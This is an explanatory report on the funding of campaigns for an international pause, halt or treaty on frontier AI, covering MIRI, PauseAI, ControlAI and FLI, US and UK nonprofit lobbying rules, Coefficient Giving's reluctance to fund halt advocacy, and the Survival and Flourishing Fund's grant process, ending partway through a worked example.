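# Who funds the campaigns for an international halt, treaty or pause on frontier AI

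## What the campaigns ask for and how such groups are paid

A few nonprofits campaign for governments to stop or pause work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They most fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, because nobody knows how to control such a system. The groups have little to sell, so they depend on gifts and grants. Critics say a few billionaires manufactured the movement, while campaigners complain that most big donors don't fund them.

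### The organisations

The oldest of the groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. From 2000 to about 2022, its staff worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. Since then, MIRI (2025) told prospective donors, it has turned to warning the public and working out how governments could halt the AI race. Its best-known product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

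PauseAI started in 2023 as a volunteer group and now has national groups in more than fifteen countries. Its global body is a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, established in February 2024. PauseAI US is a separate Californian nonprofit with its own leadership, so a donor has to choose between the two. The British group has its own company, PauseAI UK Ltd, but has relied on funding from the global body. *One year of PauseAI UK* put its costs at around £100,000 a year.

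ControlAI is led by its founder, Andrea Miotti, and works in Britain and the United States. Its staff draft bills, brief politicians, seek press coverage and make videos, according to its *About Us* page.

Donors to these groups fund different kinds of work. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI organisers Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes write that the role of ControlAI and MIRI is to draft policy and give briefings, while PauseAI's is to organise voters who will back politicians for acting. They recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

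The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns and makes grants to other groups. It organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and a statement in late 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Most of its wealth comes from a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021.

### Pause, halt and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. Governments would lift it once developers met stated safety conditions. PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty that every UN member state signs, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs and deployments. Developers could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the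 adjustable numbers inside it), if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), or if its makers can expect it to outperform GPT-4. Frontier models surpassed GPT-4 long ago, so the demand now covers everything the leading companies are training.

A halt, or prohibition, would stop the building of superintelligence with no fixed end date, and states would enforce it by law or treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one at MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's figure, and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been over the limit. Better algorithms can make up for less computing, so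 the coalition would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades.

ControlAI's founder, Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft for a worldwide moratorium on training AI above a set amount of computing.

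A pause and a halt differ less than the words suggest. The halt in MIRI's draft would also end once superintelligence can be built safely, and PauseAI states in its *Theory of Change* that it aims to "globally halt" frontier development. PauseAI adds that the problem of controlling AI may be unsolvable, in which case the pause should never end. The two demands differ mainly in how long the restrictions are expected to last. People who ask for a pause present it as an interval, while MIRI has planned for a generation of inspections.

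Pacing, a much weaker demand, means slowing frontier development through tests, waiting periods or coordination, without stopping it. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in one early version and more than 1,200 by the time Fortune (2026) reported on it. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, arguing that no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals carry on.

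"Pause" can also refer to different proposals. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Governments might one day use such a mechanism, whereas PauseAI demands that they pause now.

A donor can reasonably fund one of these demands and refuse another. The choice depends largely on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues believe that the companies are not on track to do so, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A donor who agrees will think that pacing only postpones the disaster. A donor who expects safety research to succeed with a little more time has good reason to prefer pacing, because a halt has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede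 that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, open some routes to authoritarian abuse and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares have a personal stake in those market costs.

Donors also disagree about whether a pause is feasible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their plan therefore depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and they admit that the political will for one does not exist. Da Rui and Fournes reply that people don't try to stop the race partly because they believe it can't be stopped. They also argue that organised, worried voters would help any serious safety policy, which gives donors who doubt the pause some reason to fund PauseAI anyway. Against this, a mass movement could drift into general hostility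 to AI, or industry could capture it and use the resulting rules to entrench itself. Da Rui and Fournes say they have designed the federation to guard against both dangers, but the movement is too young to have tested the design much.

### How money reaches a campaign

Individual gifts are the simplest source of funding. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, recounts in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that she left her job before the organisation existed, relying on donations of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need a tax deduction. She then found a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money for a project without charitable status. Having a sponsor let her apply to foundations.

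A foundation grant comes from an institution that has its own money and, usually, staff who assess applicants. With a recommended grant, one body assesses the applicants and a separate donor pays. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works this way, mainly with money from one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work, likewise directs money that comes mostly from the foundation Good Ventures.

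Under a matching grant, the funder pays only to the extent that other donors give. In 2025, SFF offered to match up to $1.6 million in donations to MIRI, dollar for dollar, through the end of December. This gives small donors a reason to contribute, since each dollar they give brings MIRI a second one.

A gift in cryptocurrency is a gift of property. The charity receives tokens and has to decide when to sell them. Because prices swing widely, the sale can raise much more or less than the tokens were worth on the day of the gift.

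### What the legal forms allow

MIRI and PauseAI US are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charities must limit their lobbying and stay out of election campaigns. By default, the IRS, the US tax agency, judges whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, counting volunteers' time as well as money. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

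Charities can instead choose a numerical test. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that does so may spend on lobbying 20 percent of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. It pays a 25 percent tax on any excess. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press lawmakers (Political Law Briefing, 2026).

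For a charity with MIRI's spending in 2025, about $7.1 million, the formula works out as follows:

$225,000 + 5% × ($7,100,000 − $1,500,000) = $505,000

That is roughly 7 percent of the budget, and about $126,000 of it can go to grassroots lobbying. The share shrinks as a group grows, and one that spent $50 million a year could spend only $1 million on lobbying. The numerical test counts only money, so unpaid volunteers who visit their representatives use up none of the allowance, which suits a group like PauseAI US. A charity can also do plenty of advocacy that is not lobbying, such as publishing books or giving interviews.

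ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation. According to the IRS, such a group may make lobbying its sole or primary activity. It may also engage in election campaigns as long as they are not its main business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Its donors get no tax deduction. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the difference for a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) charity. The donor can deduct all but the first $25,000, which saves 35 percent of the remainder in federal tax and brings the net cost of the gift to $658,750. For the same net cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $658,750, about a third less. PauseAI US has tried to have both kinds of organisation, with a 501(c)(4)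 "Action Fund" planned alongside its charity.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, work under tighter rules. A foundation owes a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. It may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. If it funds a 501(c)(4), it must ensure that the group spends the money only on the agreed purpose, collect full reports from the group and file its own reports with the government, under the rules in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*.

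*Stop donating to AI safety research* concludes that the law bars most foundations from giving much to 501(c)(4) groups, but "discourages" would be more accurate. The same post records a $3 million grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress on AI. A commenter on the post points out that advocacy charities with full 501(c)(3) status are also short of money, which suggests that the big funders' dislike of this kind of advocacy matters more than the tax code.

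In Britain, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits. It has no shareholders, and its members promise to cover a small fixed sum if it fails. Its lobbying is not subject to a ceiling like the American one. Britain keeps a register of consultant lobbyists, who lobby on behalf of clients, and charities and nonprofits have no general exemption. But people who lobby for their own employer need not register, according to guidance from the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists (2022), and ControlAI's staff are in this group.

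### Who has to name their donors

Very few of these groups publish their donors' names. Most American tax-exempt organisations other than private foundations and political organisations don't have to, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. A 501(c)(3) must report its larger donors to the IRS in confidence. A 501(c)(4) only has to keep the names in its own records, under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024).

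British rules seem to be no stricter. The head of Unlock Democracy, a political reform campaign, complained in Left Foot Forward's *Shadowy think tanks are a risk to the UK's democratic integrity* (2023) that think tanks had no duty to reveal their funders. This is weak evidence of what a group like ControlAI must disclose, because it is a campaigner's opinion piece and is about think tanks.

PauseAI's Dutch foundation has charitable status under Dutch tax law, which requires it to publish its plans and finances, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information* page. It also keeps a public page listing donors and the amounts they gave.

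The public record is therefore uneven. Grants from foundations and SFF can usually be traced because the funders publish them, but a large donation from an individual to a 501(c)(4) can stay unknown if neither side discloses it.

### The main funders

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype. Vitalik Buterin, who made a large gift to FLI, co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Anthropic employees, many of whom have become rich from their shares in the company, may become the next large source of funding. Many smaller donors give amounts ranging from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands.

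Moskovitz and Tuna had enough money to be the main funders of the campaigns for a pause or a halt, but for years most of it went to other AI safety work, until Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in 2026. Who funded the campaigns in the meantime, and why?

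## Why the largest AI safety funder did not pay for halt campaigns

Coefficient Giving could easily have afforded the halt campaigns. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it has given away about $7 billion since 2011 and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Much of the money goes to global health and farm animal welfare, but its AI grants are also large. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. In November 2025 it granted $36 million, about five times what MIRI spent that year, to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even when nobody can trust them.

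### The grant record

Of the main campaign groups, FLI has the clearest history with the funder. The funder, under its old name Open Philanthropy, lists six grants to FLI totaling $1.9 million. The largest, $1,186,000, was for reducing risks from AI. The other five were for general support and ranged from $100,000 to $250,000. The last grant came in 2020, more than two years before FLI's pause letter.

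These grants stopped before FLI called for a pause, so opposition to a pause probably doesn't explain why they ended. FLI received its cryptocurrency fortune in 2021, and a funder that had been giving it $100,000 or $200,000 a year then had little reason to continue.

MIRI also received money from Open Philanthropy before it turned to advocacy. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, a machine-compiled entry, puts the total at about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020. The site's own check rated the entry unverifiable, so the figure is only a rough guide. No later grant to MIRI has been found. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) attributes the $10 million gift of early 2026 to Dustin Moskovitz, without mentioning Coefficient Giving.

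The evidence is thinner for PauseAI and ControlAI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has named FLI and SFF among her funders and complained that Open Philanthropy gave her "the runaround", which suggests that she asked it for money and got none. ControlAI's donors are mostly unknown, so outsiders can't rule out a grant from Open Philanthropy, although the funder usually published its grants. Open Philanthropy probably gave these groups little or nothing while they were campaigning for a pause or a halt.

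Open Philanthropy did fund work close to that of the halt campaigns. Its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI risks. These grants and its 2024 grant to the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation show that it was willing to support AI diplomacy and even lobbying. The gap in its funding is specific to groups that want development to stop.

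The reluctance to fund halt campaigns could have come from Coefficient Giving's staff, who recommend grants, or from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which can refuse a recommendation. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, agreed that people should stop saying "OP is funding" something, because the phrase leaves out Good Ventures' decision (posting as lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes*). Other donors have since become more important. In 2025 they provided over $200 million, roughly a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed, so a proposal that Good Ventures disliked had other possible funders.

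Muehlhauser has also warned against guessing the reason for a refusal. He says that outsiders cannot infer it from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he has seen were wrong. The funder has not published its reasons for not supporting halt campaigns, so every explanation below rests on its leaders' general statements about AI and grantmaking, or on inference.

### The size of the risk and the value of a pause

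Some of Open Philanthropy's most senior AI staff thought the danger was great enough to justify a halt, though the funder as a whole may not have. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive who still worked there, published *We're Not Ready* seven months after FLI's letter. *We're Not Ready* estimated the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something much like it, at more than 10 percent if companies built very advanced AI soon and without a change of course. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote (Karnofsky 2023).

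The pause he had in mind was stricter than the one in FLI's letter. Regulators around the world would stop all general improvement of AI capabilities, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and research into algorithms that would make AI much stronger. They would lift the pause only when developers could go a step further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then reimpose it. He thought it plausible that this process should take decades. MIRI now proposes a similar halt.

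Muehlhauser also sounds much like the campaigners. Since 2010, his own reasoning has led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose all power. He becomes more agnostic when he considers how many thoughtful people disagree. He says he differs from Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology.

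The people who controlled the money were slow to take AI risk seriously. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, from October 2025, Moskovitz said he had once dismissed the danger as "sci-fi" and had expected models like GPT-2 never to scale. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, admits in his letter that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for most of her time in philanthropy she did not fully feel the urgency. Such doubts may have made the leadership slower to back drastic demands. But the organisation still became the largest funder of AI safety, so the doubts alone can't explain much of why it did not pay for halt campaigns.

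Doubts about the pause itself are a better explanation. Karnofsky feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one. If a law banned large training runs but not chip production or research on algorithms, chips would accumulate and methods would improve during the ban. If the ban then lapsed, or a company found a training method the law did not cover, AI could advance much faster than if nobody had paused, in a more intense international race. Badly designed rules could also work as an honour system, in which the most careful developers drop out and the least careful carry on.

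He would probably have welcomed an American moratorium on training runs larger than those behind the best models of the time, provided Congress passed it with broad public support. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that was patchily enforced, did not limit chips or algorithms, and was likely to be overturned by the next president. He had little confidence in either view.

Karnofsky preferred responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop scaling up its models if they become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards. People who thought the risk was remote could accept such a promise, since it would take effect only if the danger appeared. He hoped this would build wide agreement that some conditions justify a pause, and he expected governments to need stricter rules later.

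Readers of the post objected that he was too pessimistic about the public. One cited surveys in which people seemed open to a strongly enforced global pause. Another pointed out that he had influence over hundreds of millions of dollars and urged him to use Open Philanthropy's grants to make the case for stopping.

Karnofsky had already partly conceded this point in a footnote. He had no settled view on whether he should advocate a particular policy himself, but he wrote that "at least someone should be trying it", partly to learn whether campaigners could mobilise the public. By that reasoning, even a funder who doubted that a pause campaign would succeed had a case for giving it a modest grant as an experiment. His worries about partial pauses are a good reason to choose carefully which campaign to support, but a weaker reason to support none.

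Moskovitz was less enthusiastic about the idea than Karnofsky was. He told Stratechery that the people in effective altruism who want a pause are "just a particular subgroup", and added, "I'm not on that letter." Much of the early money and staff for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement built around using evidence to do the most good. Moskovitz's remark is the clearest public sign that the main donor did not share the campaigns' aim, though he gave MIRI $10 million a few months later.

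### Whether a treaty is achievable

Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she distinguishes a speculative bet from "a pure leap of faith" by looking for a credible account of how the work will lead to the goal, people with the right expertise, and a way to make progress in steps even if the goal is distant.

A halt treaty is important if the campaigners are right about the risk, and few big donors support it, but it does badly on tractability. MIRI concedes that the political will for its proposed agreement doesn't exist. Karnofsky thought it would be hard to build a large coalition around the pause he most wanted, because some people consider the risk far-fetched, others expect researchers to solve the problem in time, and others care more about keeping the United States ahead. A commenter on his post added that the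 public might support limits on training but oppose limits on hardware, which could ruin Nvidia and badly hurt its main chip manufacturer. Another replied that governments could let chipmakers keep selling chips with built-in monitoring.

Muehlhauser comes close to explaining the funder's priorities. He names the lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and he wants people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to make that argument "loudly and repeatedly". But he credits most of the concrete progress so far to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. His examples of progress include the government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice, export controls on chips, and some technical research. He says public argument may be necessary but is a small part of the work.

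The best reply is that Coefficient Giving can't have a general objection to paying for a movement that might fail, because it was an early funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more housing. Berger proudly recalls those grants in his letter. When he made the first of them in the 2010s, many academics already blamed zoning for high housing costs, but almost no organisers were pressing politicians about it. Small grants made Coefficient Giving the movement's biggest funder, and the movement has since won major reforms in New York and California. PauseAI's organisers describe much the same gap in AI policy, with plenty of experts and too few organised voters.

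A YIMBY housing group can win in one city and use the result to persuade the next, but an AI halt does little until at least the United States and China accept it. MIRI's plan offers few useful victories along the way. PauseAI has a better answer to Tuna's demand for step-by-step progress, because it can claim that a stronger movement would help pass any serious safety law.

A low chance of success isn't necessarily a reason for this funder to refuse. Berger told Smith that the funder took up AI safety a decade ago because a low probability of a very large outcome justified attention. A campaigner can make the same argument for a treaty, but it is persuasive only if the campaign raises the chance of success by enough to beat other uses of the money. Neither side has a good way to measure that.

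### China

Many people oppose a pause because it might give China the lead in AI. If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, the world may still get superintelligence from a different developer.

The campaigns reply that they do not want the United States to stop alone. PauseAI's proposed treaty and MIRI's draft would also bind China, and under MIRI's draft inspectors would monitor large stocks of chips so that neither government has to rely on the other's word. This answers the objection to the policy they propose, but a campaign can succeed at home and fail abroad, leaving the country with a pause and no treaty. One of the outcomes that worried Karnofsky was a pause in some countries but not others, with researchers moving to wherever the work continues.

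Yet even he thought that, despite this objection, an American moratorium would probably be good without any sign of progress on international enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. A unilateral pause could then be a step towards a treaty, though it would mostly give away time if he was wrong.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a way to limit that loss. Replying to Scott Alexander, a blogger who had argued against one-sided pauses, Irving describes a pause in which a single company stops its research on new capabilities, on its own terms, and moves the researchers to safety and product work. The company starts training again if others don't follow, so it risks only the ground it loses during the trial. The plan concerns companies, however, and a government may find it harder to reverse a pause quickly.

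There is little evidence that fear of China kept the funder from supporting halt campaigns. None of its leaders has publicly given China as a reason for refusing one. Moskovitz acknowledged to Stratechery that his philanthropy was involved in chip export controls, and Muehlhauser counts those controls as a success, so both evidently care how far behind China is. But a larger American lead also makes a temporary pause safer, which means someone can support both export controls and a pause.

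### Reputation and the cuts of 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of smaller causes that had made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and it stopped planning to enter new ones in the near term. The fields it decided against included research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy also raised its bar for grants that would take up Good Ventures' limited attention.

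Moskovitz said he was limited more by energy, attention and political influence than by money, and each contested grant used up some of these because he had to answer for it. He also mentioned his anxiety about retribution for his political work that year. He considered "PR risk" too narrow a term for these concerns, but said digital minds research harmed the wider cause by encouraging people to think of AI safety in terms of films like *The Terminator*.

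A grant to a group that demonstrates against AI companies could easily have taken up his attention and reduced his political influence in the same way. But neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy named halt advocacy among the causes it was leaving, and the cuts came too late to be the original reason for not funding it. By then about four years had passed since MIRI's last known grant, and PauseAI had existed for a year without becoming a known grantee. The cuts could still have discouraged staff from recommending such groups afterwards. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding digital minds research and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

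One critic who debated Muehlhauser guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures made it harder to get their money. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it in major ways, including some who don't believe AI poses a catastrophic risk. He also says its grantees often criticise the leading AI companies and that he would like them to do so more.

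The funder was attacked despite its caution. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of paying for a propaganda campaign about "Godlike" AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that AI had enormous potential and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks. Large grants to PauseAI would have made that answer harder to give. The pressure to be careful may grow as more donors join. Berger writes in his letter that working with them will bring a "somewhat appropriate" temptation to avoid risk, but that he wants to keep making occasional bets that look weird.

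The campaigns may have had their own reasons to be wary of this funder's money. Muehlhauser has pointed out that some organisations are better off without Good Ventures funding, for example because they want to keep their distance from a donor with ties to AI companies. Elmore has argued that her mix of funders gives PauseAI US more control over its mission than groups that depend on Open Philanthropy have. A protest movement against AI companies would face awkward questions if most of its budget came from an observer on Anthropic's board. These concerns may have made a refusal matter less to the campaigns, but they can't be why Elmore got "the runaround".

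### Lobbying law and results that can be checked

Legal limits explain very little of why the funder did not pay for halt campaigns. Foundations can legally give general support to charities such as MIRI and PauseAI US. The funder's grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows that it could also give to a 501(c)(4), which is the legal status of ControlAI's American arm.

A more plausible explanation is that the funder prefers work with visible results. Muehlhauser has said that because so much about AI risk is uncertain, most of the funder's money in the field has gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, and less to advocacy for particular policies. Specialists can test the papers and tools that research produces, and a funder can count a training programme's graduates. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave a first $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which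 trains AI safety researchers. MATS now takes in around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in the field. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for how much a demonstration changed the chance of a treaty.

Staff time also matters. Berger says grantmakers' time is scarce and new organisations take far more work per dollar at first. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for applications due in January 2026, lists the funder's typical AI governance grant as $200,000 to $2 million a year. PauseAI's British group is too small for a grant of that size, but MIRI and ControlAI are large enough, so size can explain the lack of funding only for the smallest groups.

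Tuna's own account of philanthropy suggests that the difficulty of measuring results shouldn't be given too much weight as an explanation. She told Stanford PACS that donors are free to support ideas that would fail a conventional cost-benefit analysis, and that this means "making decisions you can't fully defend yet". Her foundation has paid for basic science on that basis. It has also paid for YIMBY groups, whose influence on a housing law is about as hard to isolate as PauseAI's would be on a treaty.

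Berger gives a more specific reason in his letter, where he describes the funder's approach to AI as diversified, supporting work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". A halt campaign does not meet that description. A halt could save everyone if making superintelligence safe turns out to be very hard, but it would delay great benefits for little gain if the problem is manageable. Research on detecting misbehaviour in AI systems is useful in either case.

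Still, not every grant in a diversified portfolio needs to be robust. Investors diversify by holding assets that do well in different circumstances, and Berger says the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well. One percent of its technical safety spending in 2025 would have been about $1.6 million, the amount SFF offered MIRI as a matching grant that year. A funder that gave even a small probability to MIRI's view of the problem would have had reason to put some money into such work as a hedge.

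### Ties to Anthropic

Critics most often point to the funder's ties to Anthropic. Elmore said the runaround happened because Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win the AI race.

Karnofsky disclosed at the top of his post that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader asked how much these ties influenced his preference for company policies over an immediate pause. Moskovitz, who also holds a stake in Anthropic, told Stratechery that he was an observer on its board. He described a tension in supporting labs, because even safety research on their models can help create dangerous capabilities, and he did not feel he had resolved it.

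Anthropic's staff are also likely to become major donors. Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of the company's executives and expected it to be one of two main vehicles for the new philanthropy. By one estimate, the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also linked Coefficient Giving's next wave of money to the listings. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would greatly reduce those fortunes. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith, adding that his organisation lacked the same personal stakes in the companies' rivalry.

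This gives the funder's leaders a motive but does not show that they acted on it. Karnofsky publicly described a global pause that would have stopped Anthropic's main business, when his household stood to lose a great deal from one. Open Philanthropy made no grants to halt campaigns after he left in 2024, so his marriage alone cannot explain the lack of funding. Muehlhauser has written that frontier companies are creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that groups his employer funds regularly advocate policies that almost all of these companies appear to oppose. If that is right, the funder was willing to support rules that would cost Anthropic money.

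A conflict of interest can be subtler than Elmore suggests. People who know a company's founders, sit in on its board meetings and trust its intentions may come to see its plans as reasonable and a demand to shut it down as naive, without thinking about their shares. Moskovitz cited his place in Anthropic's boardroom as one reason to believe that he and his colleagues understand how the world works. He may be right, but he would probably feel the same way if being there had biased him.

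Several motives could explain the same grants. A funder would pass over MIRI and give to Redwood if it doubted that a treaty was achievable, wanted results it could check, or worried about its reputation. Someone who wanted Anthropic to prosper might make the same choice, because safety research and training programmes supply AI companies with staff and methods. According to Berger's letter, MATS alumni are a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Internal assessments of rejected applications might help show which motives mattered, but the funder hasn't published any.

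Given the public evidence, it is hard to argue that the senior AI staff disbelieved in the risk, that the law prevented the funder from supporting halt campaigns, or that the 2024 cuts began the pattern. The explanation with the most direct support is doubt about what a halt campaign would achieve, which Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both expressed in writing. The next best supported is Moskovitz's own position, since he said he was not part of the pause camp. Anthropic's influence remains an inference, though a reasonable one given how many of the people involved had ties to the company.

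### What changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving did not announce a new policy on halt advocacy in its main public statements in 2026. In his March 2026 letter, Berger admits that people who expected rapid AI progress predicted events better than he did, and describes a new effort to prepare for very advanced AI arriving soon. He takes no position on a pause, a halt or a treaty. The call for governance proposals invited work on policy, law and international coordination, which could include research on how a treaty might work, but it did not invite proposals for campaigns.

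In 2026, Tuna told Stanford PACS that the funder has three priorities for AI: making the abilities of frontier systems more visible, developing technical and policy safeguards against the worst risks, and training people for the field. When describing the safeguards, she mentioned think tanks that work on policy responses, but none of her examples involved stopping development.

By then slowing down had become a respectable position in the industry. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The commitments made it less risky for a funder's reputation to support a slowdown, and perhaps a pause too. Shortly before they were made, Berger told Smith that creating guardrails was a natural role for philanthropy,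 since governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves, but guardrails are much less restrictive than a prohibition.

Some critics believe the funder was already behind the calls for a slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) traces connections between Coefficient Giving and *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from AI company employees. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. This overlap in people doesn't show that Coefficient Giving paid for the letter, and the letter asked for much less than MIRI or PauseAI wants.

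## How Jaan Tallinn's money is allocated through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, kept funding MIRI after it began to campaign for a halt. Most of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organised about $152 million in gifts and grants between 2019 and 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its homepage. The yearly total rose from $2 million in 2019 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025. That year, Coefficient Giving spent more than four times as much on technical AI safety alone. But SFF's way of choosing grants gives an unusual group a better chance of funding.

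### From application to grant

SFF calls its procedure the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders in each round agree on four to twelve outside "recommenders" to read the applications. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, and Tallinn was the only funder. Six recommenders were on a Main Track, three on a Fairness Track focused on using AI to help the disempowered, and three on a Freedom Track focused on preventing AI from concentrating authority. Recommenders on any track could fund any eligible applicant.

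Recommenders draw a curve for each applicant, rather than voting, to show how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The curve can fall or stay flat but never rise, because a group spends its first dollars on its most valuable work. The recommenders meet several times to debate the applications and revise their curves as they go.

Tallinn draws curves too, but his are for the recommenders and determine how much money each one controls. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that the software then goes round the recommenders in turn. Each time, the recommender's next $1,000 goes to whichever applicant their curves rate highest, given what every applicant has already received. This continues until the budgets run out. Tallinn has the final say, and he can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

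### An example with two recommenders

Suppose Anna and Ben each control $200,000, and a research lab and a protest group have applied. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the software hands out money in steps of $100,000. The invented figures below show how much good each recommender thinks a dollar would do at each step.

| Step | Anna: lab | Anna: protest group | Ben: lab | Ben: protest group |
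|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second $100,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Third $100,000 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

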